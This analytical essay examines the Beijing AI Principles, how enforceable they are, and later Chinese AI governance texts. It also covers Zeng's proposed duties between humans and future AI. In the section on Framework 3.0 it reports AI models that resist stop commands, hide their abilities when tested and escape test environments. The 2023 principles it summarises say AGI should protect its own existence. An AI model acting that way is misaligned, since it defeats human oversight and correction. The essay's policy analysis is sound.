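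The principle calls for caution in promoting applications that may have a huge impact on employment, so a developer can build one without falling under it. If a company sells software that can handle 80% of the calls at a call centre with 10,000 staff, caution would plausibly mean a trial at one site, time for retraining and a redesign of the remaining jobs around difficult calls. The principle does not require the call centre to keep anyone, and the developer does not decide who is dismissed. It is also unclear from the principle whether 10,000 jobs count as a huge impact. The word "huge" is missing from the China Daily version, where precaution applies to any application that may affect employment, which would cover most business software.

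A more recent Chinese statement is easier to check. HK01's *世界AI大會提15項共識* (2026) reports fifteen points of consensus from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. One calls for systematic assessment of AI's effects on the job market, for skills training and for protecting workers' dignity. It is easier for an outsider to find out whether such an assessment exists than to inspect an attitude.

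### "Harmony and Cooperation" and the "malicious AI race"

"Harmony and Cooperation" asks for a system of AI governance that crosses disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions. The system is meant to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governance and cope jointly with AI's impact in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In the China Daily report, Zeng said he hoped for deep cooperation among organisations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". He was describing cooperation among human institutions here, not a partnership between people and machines.

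The Beijing AI Principles do not define a "malicious race", so it is unclear whether the term covers a dangerous race in which nobody means harm. Suppose two laboratories each need six months to test a new model, and whichever launches first will win most of the customers. Each fears that the other will cut the testing short, so both cut it to two weeks, though neither wants an unsafe launch. In English, "malicious" suggests ill will, and if the clause requires that, it does not cover this case. Chinese has a common phrase for cut-throat competition, 恶性竞争, that is sometimes translated as "malicious competition". If the clause means something like that, it covers the two laboratories.

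The wider reading fits the remedy better, because cooperation would solve the laboratories' problem and good intentions would not. If one laboratory tests for six months and its competitor does not, it loses its customers to that competitor. The two could agree on a minimum testing period or share their test results. The clause suggests agreements of this kind but contains no request for any developer to slow down.

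A campaigner for slower AI development could quote the Beijing clause against laboratories that rush, but China's foreign ministry has used nearly the same phrase in answering people who want to slow down. In September 2026 a reporter asked the ministry about calls for a slower pace from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei (who heads the American AI company Anthropic) and others. Amodei had also called China's AI development a threat to American security. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "malicious competition", like talk of threats and the stirring up of conflict, would help nobody and would damage international efforts to govern AI.

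*Beyond the AI race* (2026), an opinion piece from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, takes a position closer to the clause and asks whether leading nations can turn competition into cooperation.

### "Long-term Planning"

The last principle covers augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends human abilities. Zeng uses AGI to mean AI that reaches the human level in all cognitive functions, and superintelligence to mean AI that surpasses that level. Continuous research on the potential risks of all three "should be encouraged". "Strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature".

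The principle sets a very ambitious goal but uses the weakest verbs in the text. A ministry could satisfy the first sentence by funding a few research posts, and a laboratory could satisfy the second by discussing a plan and rejecting it. "Strategic designs" might mean technical designs for safe systems or plans for how society should prepare. The principle neither approves nor forbids building superintelligence, and it does not specify a warning sign at which developers should stop.

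"Be Responsible" and "Control Risks" apply to AI in general, including the most advanced systems, so a laboratory working on AGI has obligations beyond "Long-term Planning". A developer that trains a model close to the human level should take concrete action on its risks now, whatever others do about long-term research. "Long-term Planning" is most useful for systems that nobody has built yet, because the other principles have no product to apply to.

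### What a breach would look like

The requirements in the fifteen principles vary widely in strength. Some state aims, such as the progress of society, while others set standards of conduct, such as taking concrete action on risks. One clause is a prohibition, and several others only encourage. The table lists the duties that fall on developers, including some from the use and governance groups that they would share with operators or governments. Its examples of breaches are hypothetical.

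| Duty | Strength | What a breach would look like | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Good": benefit people and the environment | Aim | A developer runs an energy-hungry service with no plausible public benefit | Hardly, because a developer can nearly always claim some benefit |
| "For Humanity": respect privacy and rights | Standard of conduct | A developer trains a model on private messages without permission | Only after a leak, or if the model repeats the messages |
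| "For Humanity": no AI against people | Prohibition | A company builds a system to defraud pensioners by telephone | Often, once victims complain, but secret customers may stay hidden |
| "Be Responsible": act on risks | Standard of conduct | Tests show that a model helps fraudsters, and the developer launches it unchanged | Only with internal documents or a whistleblower |
| "Control Risks": keep improving safety | Standard of conduct | An agent keeps deleting users' files, and the developer has stopped working on the fault | Partly: users see the failures but not the effort |
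| "Be Ethical": reduce discrimination | Standard of conduct | A hiring tool rejects qualified women more often, and the developer leaves it alone | Yes, by sending in many matched applications |
| "Be Ethical": make systems auditable | Standard of conduct | A developer keeps no record of what its agent does | Only by asking for the records |
| "Be Diverse and Inclusive" | Aim | A developer never tests its speech system on regional dialects | The system's failures, yes; the missing tests, no |
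| "Open and Share" | Encouragement | None: a developer that keeps everything closed has declined an invitation | The closed system is visible |
| "Informed-consent": allow withdrawal | Standard of conduct, shared with operators | A service keeps using a person's data after the person withdraws it | Hardly, without access to the servers |
| "Optimizing Employment": be cautious | Standard of conduct, shared with employers and governments | A developer sells job-replacing software to a whole industry without a trial | The sales, yes; the lack of caution, only partly |
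| "Harmony and Cooperation": avoid a malicious race | Aim, shared with rivals and governments | A laboratory cuts its safety tests because a rival has announced a launch | The launch date, yes; the reason, no |
| "Long-term Planning": study long-term risks | Encouragement | No clear breach, even if a laboratory pursues superintelligence and does no research on its risks | Partly, from publications and job advertisements |

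The standards of conduct mostly concern effort and care, and the evidence for those is in a company's files. The prohibition is easier to test because it concerns what AI does to people, and an outsider can often see a harm or a product's behaviour. For the other standards, an auditor with access to test results and records could answer many of the questions in the table. The Beijing AI Principles ask for more auditable systems, but they do not name an auditor or give anyone a right to see the files.

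This was a common weakness in 2019. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools and methods, found that the Beijing text closely resembled other principle sets. It argued that the field had largely agreed on what ethical AI should be and now needed to work out how to build it. It warned that without practical guidance, companies might engage in "ethics bluewashing", making themselves look more ethical than they are.

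Changing technology is a reason to update detailed standards, but it does not excuse the principles' vague wording. A precise standard written for the systems of 2019 would admittedly have suited later agents badly, and "Adaptation and Moderation" warns against rules that do not match the technology.

### A laboratory about to release an agent

A laboratory might train an agent, a model that can browse the web and write and run programs for hours with little supervision. If it published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the laboratory could not take the weights back. Chinese developers face the choice of whether to publish weights in practice. Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, and Tsinghua CISS cites it as a sign of how fast China's most advanced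 AI is improving.

Suppose that in tests the agent breaks into 12 of 100 practice websites. Safeguards cut the number to 1, but a few days of retraining brings it back to 12.

Several principles support releasing the agent's weights. With open weights, a hospital in a poor province could run the agent on its own machines, without depending on a big company or sending patients' data away. This is close to the "Open and Share" goal of equal opportunities for different regions, and "Be Diverse and Inclusive" also supports it. Outside researchers could examine the model closely, which would improve transparency, one of the goals of "Be Ethical".

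Other principles count against it. "Control Risks" calls for controllability and for the safety of the environment where the system operates, but the laboratory would lose control of every copy. "Be Responsible" calls for concrete action on risks, but the laboratory knows that its main action, the safeguards, will not last. "Informed-consent" calls for the ability to shut down the service if something goes wrong, which the laboratory would not have, and the owners of the websites would have no say.

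It is unclear whether release would breach the prohibition in "For Humanity", because the laboratory would not itself break into anything. Release may breach the clause if it covers harm that a developer can foresee others causing, but does not if it covers only the developer's own use.

Under the heading of the group, research and development should observe all seven principles, and nothing suggests that their order on the page is a ranking. The best argument in the text for putting safety first is a reasonable one based on wording. Efforts "should be made" under "Control Risks", while open platforms are only "encouraged". But even if safety does come first, the standard in "Control Risks" is only continuing improvement. The laboratory cut the break-ins from 12 to 1, so it can say that it has complied.

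*The State of AI Ethics Report* quotes a Chinese engineering ethics textbook that does rank its values: "responsibility precedes freedom". Such a rule would favour caution, but it would not set a limit on the number of break-ins.

The laboratory could also compromise, since an open platform need not mean open weights. It could offer the agent as an online service that anyone may use, keep records of its use, and cut off users who attack websites. The laboratory would keep control of the agent, but as a gatekeeper it would hold the kind of power that "Open and Share" is meant to limit. It could also publish a smaller model that cannot break into websites, or give security researchers the full model three months early so that they can find and repair the flaws.

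A sensible test would compare the retrained agent with public models, because attackers can use those today. If public models already break into 11 of the 100 websites, publishing the weights adds little danger, but if they break into only 1, it adds a great deal and the laboratory should withhold the weights. This test fits "Be Responsible" well, but a laboratory would have to devise it itself.

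The same tension remained seven years later. HK01's summary of the 2026 conference includes a call for open source with protection for intellectual property, and a call for leading companies to develop AI prudently and equip large models with the necessary guardrails, but doesn't rank them. It also includes a more specific call for clear limits on what agents may decide and a way to trace what they do. A laboratory that publishes its weights cannot guarantee either, because users can remove the limits and switch off the records.

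A more detailed guideline could set priorities. *Artificial Intelligence for Children* includes a "Children first" value, which gives priority to children's needs and rights in design and use. Its clause on openness covers sharing experience and methods of governance but does not mention sharing models. A guideline for open-weight agents would need to set a similar priority by specifying a test result at which a laboratory must hold back the weights and giving an outsider the right to check that result.

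## Whether the principles bind anyone

The Beijing AI Principles have no legal force. The organisations that endorsed them in 2019 publicly promised to follow them, but the text contains no procedure for checking whether they do. Similar ideas later entered Chinese state policy. General rules from 2023 required ethics reviews of some AI projects, and measures from 2026 adapted the review procedure to AI. The 2026 measures do not include the fifteen principles among the laws and policies they list as their basis.

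### Four kinds of commitment

Suppose a company makes door locks that recognise faces, and it accepts the principle that it should not keep pictures of residents without their permission. It could commit itself to this in four ways:

- **Signing.** The company signs a public text that contains the principle. If it breaks the promise, residents and journalists can quote its own words against it, and it may lose customers.
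- **Internal policy.** The company writes the principle into its own rules. A manager can then stop a product that breaks them. Outsiders may never learn of a breach, though, and the company can change the rules whenever it likes.
- **Audit.** An outsider searches the company's servers for pictures and reports the result. This works only if the auditor can see everything and somebody acts on the report.
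- **Legal liability.** A regulator can fine the company, or a resident can sue it, whether or not it ever signed anything.

There is good evidence only that organizations signed the Beijing AI Principles, and even some of those signatures are unclear, because an industry alliance endorsed the text and its members may not have done so themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, a later industry text recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the companies that signed. A critic could therefore hold Alibaba to those commitments without first arguing about who spoke for it.

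An endorser could also have adopted the fifteen principles as internal policy. The text calls for implementation in general terms, but it does not require endorsers to change their own rules or report doing so. Some companies in the alliance have ethics bodies. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, said in May 2026 that the company had set up an ethics committee for large language models from the outset and invited outside experts to join the discussion, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). In that account, he does not connect the committee with the Beijing AI Principles or mention any product it stopped.

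The principles provide for no auditor, regular reports or complaints procedure. The drafters' own research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists five projects on its projects page, and none of them involves checking whether the endorsers keep their promise. A university may have run its own checks, but the public would have no way of seeing them.

The text also contains no penalty, but a contract could provide one. If a hospital bought a diagnostic system under a contract that required compliance with the fifteen principles, it could sue the supplier for a breach. The court would then have to decide what "sufficiently" respecting privacy means, and the word is vague enough to give the supplier many possible arguments.

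### The criticism of the endorsers

In 2019 TechNode criticized the Beijing AI Principles for lacking concrete steps for implementation, and said they were hard to take seriously given how China was using AI at the time.

TechNode thought every set of AI principles up to then was similarly vague, and it wanted technical detail on how to build systems that follow the stated values. The complaint is fair for the fifteen principles, because a developer can satisfy most of them by showing some effort. A short founding text could reasonably leave the detail to later documents, but its value then depends on whether anyone writes those documents and whether companies follow them.

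The second complaint concerned surveillance. Alibaba had developed a "smart city" system in Hangzhou and brought it to Shanghai in May 2019, with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras. Baidu was helping to build Xiong'an, a new high-tech city. TechNode also pointed to the government's Skynet and Sharp Eyes programmes for monitoring people inside China, and to mass surveillance of certain ethnic groups. In August 2018, researchers funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China and another Chinese programme had published a paper on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity.

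The evidence about Alibaba and Baidu bears most directly on the endorsers, because both companies belonged to the alliance that endorsed the text. TechNode also criticised Huawei and the insurer Ping An for their work on cameras and digital identity, but neither appears in its own list of endorsers. The Shanghai project dates from the same month as the principles, so it can't show that Alibaba broke an earlier promise, though it does show what kind of business a member of an endorsing alliance was in. Testing whether Alibaba kept the promise would require finding out whether it turned down or changed any surveillance contract afterwards.

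It is also debatable whether city cameras breach the principles. A city could argue that they help find lost children and catch thieves, and the principles don't specify how much respect for privacy is enough. Sorting people by ethnicity is much harder to defend. TechNode argued that its purpose is to identify a person's group for profiling, rather than the individual. On almost any reading, a developer who built such a system for the police after May 2019 would be acting against the call to reduce discrimination, but nobody was responsible for declaring it a breach.

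Universities, research institutes and an alliance signed the principles, while the government runs Skynet. This could be said in the endorsers' defense, but it weakens the principles in another way, because the most important buyer of surveillance technology made no promise. TechNode thought the drafters had probably written the principles sincerely and praised their track record.

### What the drafters did next

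The Beijing AI Principles respond to the charge of vagueness under "Subdivision and Implementation", which calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. The drafters then produced a set concerning children, *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, which fifteen organisations endorsed. This time several companies signed in their own names, including Xiaomi, Megvii, the tutoring company TAL and the software company 360. Tutoring companies sell directly to families, so TAL's signature is more relevant here than another research institute's would have been.

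Megvii's signature is the most interesting because the critics had facial recognition in mind. A camera at the entrance to a shopping centre has to process a face before it can identify it as a child's, so a company that took the stricter privacy rules for children seriously would have to change how it handles everyone's images. The endorsement does not show whether Megvii made such a change.

*Artificial Intelligence for Children* also calls for long-term follow-up studies, periodic assessment and "strict review and accountability mechanisms", but does not set any of them up. Other organisations can write in to endorse the text and take part in its implementation, but it gives no address where a parent can complain about an endorser who seems to have broken it. The text is more specific than the 2019 principles, but endorsing it is still only a promise.

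According to the research centre, AI Governance Online helps developers evaluate their research, products and services for technical, ethical and social risks, and gives them an automated report with relevant cases and suggestions. This could help a careful team that has overlooked something, such as the effect of a hiring tool on older applicants. The report depends on what the developer enters, so it is less useful against a team that wants to hide a problem. The centre does not say how many people use the tool or give an example of a product that changed because of it.

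The drafters' follow-up work also included surveys on facial recognition, which at least dealt with the technology that had drawn criticism. A regulator can use evidence of public unease as a reason to act, but camera makers are free to ignore the survey results.

The guideline, the tool and the surveys gave developers more guidance than the principles' fifteen short paragraphs, but none of them gave outsiders the power to inspect a company.

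### Similar ideas in state policy

A government text could cite the Beijing AI Principles, share an author with them or resemble them. A citation would be the best evidence that the principles influenced the text. Resemblance is weak evidence, because nearly every set of AI principles calls for fairness, privacy and safety.

| State text | Force | Link to the Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
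| National Governance Principles, June 2019 | Soft law from a government committee | Zeng worked on both, and some of the wording is close |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Soft law | Resemblance, probably by way of the national principles |
| Ethics-review measures, March 2026 | Mandatory review, with penalties under other laws | Resemblance only; the measures name other texts as their basis |
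| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark | Resemblance only; the preface names other predecessors |

The National Governance Principles came first. In New America's translation, the eight headings are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance, meaning rules that change as the technology does. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records them as a document of the central government and also describes them as "aspirational". Both descriptions fit, because a government committee backed the principles but a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

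The principle of "Harmony and friendliness" begins with the common well-being of humanity. AI should conform to human values, promote "human-machine harmony" and serve the progress of civilisation, on the condition that society's security is protected and human rights are respected. Harmony is one of several aims, and the principle gives machines no interests of their own. Another English version, on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses the heading "Harmony and Human-friendly", which makes it clearer that AI should be friendly to humans.

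The two versions also differ in strength. In New America's version, developers should eliminate bias and discrimination, but in the institute's they should do so "as much as possible". A single English verb is therefore not a reliable measure of how strict the national text is.

The overlap with the Beijing text includes specific proposals as well as general values such as fairness. Both texts call for ways to withdraw personal data and for preventing monopolies over data and platforms. Both end by calling for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI, so that AI will always be beneficial. It looks as if one text's drafters knew the other text, or the same person contributed similar sentences to both.

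Zeng, who worked on both texts, is the obvious candidate for a link between them, but his seat on the committee does not prove that the Beijing principles shaped the national ones. The committee was already at work in May 2019, so its ideas could have influenced the Beijing text instead. Other members may also have brought the same ideas from widely read foreign principles. The national principles cite no sources that could settle this.

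The committee followed with a longer text in September 2021. Article 3 of the science ministry's *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), known in English as the Ethical Norms, puts the public interest first and promotes "human–machine harmony and friendliness" (人机和谐友好). The phrase most likely came from the first national principle, which is headed "harmony and friendliness" and refers to harmony between humans and machines, so any debt to the Beijing text is indirect.

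The Ethical Norms are much clearer than the Beijing text about what a person can refuse. Under the Norms, people have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop an AI system at any time. Providers should also offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where necessary. An elderly patient could therefore ask a hospital for a human receptionist, whereas the Beijing text would require only "sufficient informed-consent". However, the Norms are soft law, so the patient could cite them to the hospital but could not sue under them.

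The same article requires that AI always remain under human control and makes humans ultimately responsible. Official policy in 2021 therefore treated harmony and human control as compatible, and its demand for control was more precise than its demand for harmony.

### The ethics-review measures of 2026

The ethics-review measures of 2026 impose actual duties. The industry ministry and its partners issued them on 20 March, and they took effect that day, but the public announcement came only on 3 April. The Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprinted the full Chinese text in a bulletin.

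The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do such work are responsible for reviewing it and must set up an ethics committee. Geopolitechs, in its commentary, concludes that all of them need one. However, under Article 12, organisations that have no committee, or whose committee cannot do the review, apply to an outside service centre, as do researchers who belong to no organisation.

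According to Geopolitechs, the person in charge of a project must apply before it starts, with a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. The application also needs a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethics rules. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

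The committee has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese (修改后再审) means a new review after modification, so a developer who makes the changes must have the project reviewed again before continuing. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal within three working days, and if the grounds are good, the committee decides again within seven. Projects with no more risk than everyday life can have a simplified review by two or more committee members.

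After approval, the committee normally reviews the project again at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it. Three types of work also need a second examination by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise society or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

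If a company developed software to change patients' drug doses without asking a doctor, its own committee would have up to 30 days to review it, and the outside experts would then have up to 30 more. The company could wait up to 60 days, plus any extension and the time it took to prepare the papers. Follow-up reviews would normally come at least every six months.

A service can be exempt from the second examination if it already has to register with the authorities or obtain approval under the rules for deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and those rules already require ethical compliance. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's explanation of the measures, presents this exemption as relief for companies. It also means that the outside experts may never review a popular chatbot, even though it can influence opinion.

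A developer who breaks the measures faces investigation and "corresponding penalties" under other laws. Article 32 names those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The measures contain no fines of their own, so the punishment depends on which of these laws the developer has also broken. A company that trained a model on stolen medical records would clearly face penalties, but it is unclear whether one that skipped the review of a harmless project would.

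For most projects, the reviewers work for or on behalf of the organisation proposing the project. The measures require steps to protect the committee's independence, and organisations must register their committees on a national platform and submit yearly reports. Officials can therefore find out whether a committee exists and what it claims to have done. These requirements go well beyond the Beijing text, but an ordinary project can still pass review without any outsider examining the system itself.

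Committees also have to check for "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a term that fits delivery riders' complaints well. A platform that developed a new dispatch system would have to show its committee how the system prevents such exploitation. Riders might argue that outside experts should also review the system, because it makes decisions by itself and affects their safety on the road. The platform would probably answer that the system is only logistics software. The measures do not reserve a committee seat for workers.

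The committees assess human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy, all of which overlap with the Beijing text. But Geopolitechs finds the same criteria broadly similar to Western frameworks, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) summarizes their focus in terms that would fit almost any set of principles. The guideline's first article lists harmony among its aims, alongside fairness, justice, safety and responsible innovation, but one shared word is weak evidence that the guideline derives from the Beijing text.

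The measures cite three sources as their basis: the law on scientific and technological progress, a March 2022 policy on science ethics from the Communist Party and the government, and the general rules for ethics reviews in all sciences, which already covered AI. The ministries adopted those general rules on 7 September 2023 and published them a month later, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The industry ministry gives the same basis in its explanation and does not mention the Beijing AI Principles.

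The list of risks also includes public order, which none of the fifteen principles covers. CSET summarised the draft measures as a requirement to confirm that technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Under the same rules, a review could protect riders from a harmful algorithm and stop an app that helped them organise.

In a July article for Global Times (2026), Zeng himself described China's AI governance from the National Governance Principles of 2019 to the measures of 2026 without mentioning the Beijing AI Principles. He credited the measures with turning the aspiration of "AI for Good" into practice. He was writing about the Chinese government's achievements, so he had little reason to mention a text from BAAI. But if he believed that his fifteen principles had led to the measures, the article was a good place to say so.

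It is too early to tell how strictly officials will apply the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provinces and cities with national pilot zones for AI. Developers elsewhere have the same formal duties but may wait longer for a working service centre or an inspection.

### Framework 3.0 and human control

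China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, following earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats version 2.0 as a roadmap for technical standards. Version 3.0 has the same basic design. It classifies risks, proposes technical remedies and adds measures for organisations and the state.

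The risks have become much more concrete since 2019. The Beijing text encouraged research into what very advanced AI might one day do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses reports of models continuing to run after a user told them to stop, hiding their abilities when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might not be able to predict or control its speed and direction.

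The Framework also addresses the release of open models, which the Beijing text leaves unresolved. TC260 lists the removal of safeguards from open models as a risk, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

None of this is binding by itself. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the Framework is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. A company that disregards it breaks no rule but might face questions from the regulator that guided the drafting. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes the Framework as feeding into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry, which in turn shape companies' routines.

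Later steps in this chain can be much stricter than the first. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. A May 2026 policy already recommends that developers improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that they leave the final decision to users. If the standard comes into force, developers could be legally required to do what was at first only recommended.

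The Framework's stated origins also lie outside the Beijing text. TC260 writes in the preface that the Framework builds on versions 1.0 and 2.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023. The internet regulator guided the drafters, whereas the science ministry had set up the committee behind the 2019 and 2021 texts. Individual experts may have advised both groups, but TC260 does not mention the fifteen principles in the preface.

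The Framework's fifth principle ends with the aim of ensuring that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The Ethical Norms of 2021, an earlier state text, contain exactly the same words. "Human–machine harmony", which appeared beside them in 2021, is in neither the Framework's preface nor its five principles. China Daily reported that version 2.0 introduced the principle on preventing loss of control, along with an annex requiring ultimate human control and the alignment of AI with human values.

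A few months before the Framework, the same committee issued ethics guidelines for AI applications. They are also a reference document without legal force, and Tsinghua University, which had endorsed the Beijing text, helped to write them. According to the World Internet Conference, the guidelines give humans leadership over AI, advise users to treat it as "a tool to assist real life", and warn them against emotional dependence and against letting AI replace real relationships. Zeng's principles of 2018 and 2023 differ sharply because they also address what humans might owe to AI.

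## Duties between humans and AI in the 2018 and 2023 principles

Most AI principles concern what people owe one another when they build or use AI. Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles of 2018 also included duties that humans would owe to AI, such as respecting its privacy. In 2023 he, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun developed the idea into 22 principles for a future society in which some AI is alive. They regard today's AI as lifeless, so these duties would begin only with much more advanced systems.

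### The Harmonious AI Principles of 2018

Zeng published the Harmonious AI Principles on a website of the Institute of Automation. The original page is now hard to reach, so readers depend mainly on other people's descriptions. The fullest is in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019), a handbook chapter on China, Japan and South Korea. The chapter lists six concepts, and the 2023 text has a closely similar concept for each.

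| Concept of 2018, as Gal describes it | Nearest principle of 2023 | What the 2023 version specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Humanization, to strengthen interaction between AI and humans | "Nature-inspired Humanization" | The mechanisms of AI should draw on natural intelligence |
| Empathy and altruism, for a harmonious society | "Empathy and Altruism" | Advanced AI should equal or surpass humans in both |
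| Human empathy towards AI | "Empathy" | Humans should not do to AI what they would not want it to do to them |
| Privacy for AI | "Respect privacy for AI" | The duty lapses if the AI challenges human safety |
| No bias against machines that are about as risky as humans | "Avoid Bias and Discrimination" | Humans should not discriminate against "higher intelligent lives" |
| Legal limits on how humans treat AI | "Legal Adaptation" | Humans should shape laws for a society with new kinds of members |

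Gal describes each concept in a few words, so the 2018 text may already have contained some of what the last column lists. She also chose the concepts because they were unusual. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) reports that the 2018 set touched on most of the topics found in other sets, without much detail. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Heath, 2020) describes the set's aim as harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism, but it is summarising Gal's chapter, so it is not independent evidence of the original text.

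The concept about bias is the easiest of the six to defend. If human drivers and driverless cars each cause one crash per million kilometres, a city that bans only driverless cars is treating equal risks unequally. The ban would be reasonable if driverless cars caused three crashes over the same distance. This argument doesn't require believing that cars have feelings, but empathy and privacy make sense as duties to AI only if AI has something of its own to protect.

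Gal also reports that Zeng thought the duties should run in both directions because he believed that harmony depended on reciprocity, and that the safest way to build AI was to give it a sense of self so that it could empathise with humans. But reciprocity is only one possible reason for treating AI well. If it is the only reason, humans would have no duty to treat an AI well if it could suffer but did nothing for them. They would have that duty if suffering is itself a reason.

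### From human-centred to harmonious design

After comparing existing AI principles in 2018, Zeng and colleagues made three recommendations, the last of which contains the general argument for harmonious design. They wrote that existing principles concentrated on beneficial, human-centred design and overlooked the coming transformation of human society. They recommended a "more harmonious design" that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The Beijing AI Principles, published a few months later, did not include this recommendation, though the last principle took up another of the three, long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence.

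The paper gives the argument in only a few lines and leaves readers to fill in the steps. The argument seems to be that future AI will think and live, that things which think and live matter for their own sake, and that principles about how AI serves people would therefore leave out some of those they affect. The paper does not defend the first step, which is a prediction, or the second, which is a moral claim.

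It does quote organisations that disagree about both. IBM rejected the prediction, expecting that cognitive systems would "not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". The engineering association IEEE recommended that, for the foreseeable future, AI should not have rights equal to human rights and should always be subordinate to human judgement. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence would let an AI become a member or "quasi-member" of society if it followed the same ethical guidelines as the organisation's human members. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian set of principles, aims to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel.

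The Montreal wording points to a weakness in the phrase "cognitive living systems". If suffering is what matters, neither cognition nor life is the right criterion. A program might plan brilliantly without feeling anything, a chicken feels pain even though it plans very little, and a criterion based on life would include plants.

A defender of human-centred AI could also reply that people already protect other beings through human institutions. Parliaments pass animal welfare laws although animals can't vote, and they could pass similar laws for an AI that suffers. This reply works well as long as people care about the AI. But a harmonious principle, unlike a strictly human-centred one, still gives a reason to protect the AI when people stop caring.

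Zeng went further in his later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, arguing that aligning AI with human values is not enough because a symbiotic society also requires human values to be able to change. He expected changing human values to be the harder task, since human minds evolve slowly and AI that can evolve itself would adapt more easily.

Some change of this kind is surely right. A society that discovered its machines could suffer ought to revise its view of them. But people also use their values to judge whether AI is doing harm. If they learn to want whatever AI provides, they can all report perfect harmony whether or not AI is harming them by their earlier standards. Zeng's slides contain no test for distinguishing moral progress from people giving up their standards in this way.

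Zeng also has a more positive ideal of harmony, in which all life forms evolve together rather than in competition, as Gal reports in an essay for Nesta, an innovation foundation. Nature has parasites too, so this ideal has to be an aim for how people should arrange things rather than a description of nature.

Not all Asian policy favors harmonious design, either. In Gal's account, South Korean policy puts humans clearly above machines, and Chinese official policy also treats AI mostly as a tool. She calls Zeng's principles a rare written example of what a partnership with AI might look like. Even the IEEE passage on subordination comes from a second version of its guidelines. According to Sharma (2017), in *Robots bring Asia into the AI research ethics debate*, critics had found the first version too Western, and the IEEE was revising it with feedback from Asia.

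### Who belongs to the society of 2023

The drafters of the text on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance start with five forms of intelligent life, which they call the "human-based" core:

- humans as evolution made them
- humans with augmented intelligence, who extend their abilities with technology such as brain–computer interfaces
- digital humans, which are copies of people in the digital world, made for example by uploading a mind
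- AGI
- superintelligence

The wider society adds animals, plants, artificial animals and artificial plants, bringing the total to nine. Artificial animals could keep people company as pets, but the drafters want society to include them for the sake of their own lives as well as their usefulness. The drafters also allow for further forms of life.

Present-day AI belongs to neither group. The drafters call it "machine intelligence" and give it the job of serving the five core forms.

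Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence. Four concern design. AI should take inspiration from nature, be easy for humans to live with, and have consciousness, emotion, and empathy with altruism. Four concern how AI treats others. It should keep itself and others safe, respect privacy, avoid bias about humans, and help people who explicitly need it to become augmented or digital humans. The remaining three are that it should follow human morality as far as it can, obey the law, and protect its own existence.

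Six principles apply to humans, who should respect life, follow a version of the golden rule, respect AI's privacy, avoid discrimination, check the AI they build, and adapt their laws. Five more apply to both humans and AI and cover respect for each other's rights and autonomy, respect for different kinds of intelligence, cooperation, mutual trust, and care for the environment.

Under the principle on cooperation, humans, augmented humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence should all take part in developing the society's principles and laws. "Take part" could mean anything from being consulted to voting. If it means voting, an AGI could perhaps gain a large advantage by copying itself many times before an election, and the principles include no rule for counting copies.

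### Consciousness as a design goal

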